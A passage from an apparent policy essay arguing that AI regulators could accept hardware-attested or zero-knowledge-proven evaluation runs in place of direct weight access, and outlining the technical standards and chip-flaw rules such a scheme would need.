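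None of these laws prevents a developer from offering an attestation voluntarily. *Attestable Audits* suggests in its policy brief that future AI legislation might explicitly endorse such methods, partly because developers would then bear more of the cost of testing. A sensible rule would let the regulator demand access to a model but allow the developer to satisfy the demand with an attested run of the regulator's test. The developer could then no longer refuse on the grounds that its weights are secret.

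Before regulators could rely on such a rule, they would need technical standards that current AI laws don't provide. One would list what an attestation must cover, including the weights, numerical precision, system prompt, safety classifiers, tools and number of attempts. Another would specify which chips and software are acceptable and who reviews them. For zero-knowledge proofs, the regulator would have to set the largest acceptable chance of error and how closely the provable copy must match the released model.

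Regulators also need a rule for chips that turn out to be insecure. If researchers find a serious flaw in an enclave in June, the regulator can no longer be sure that a score the enclave signed in March is genuine. The developer should have to keep the tested weights for a fixed period so that the regulator can order the same test on a chip without the flaw.
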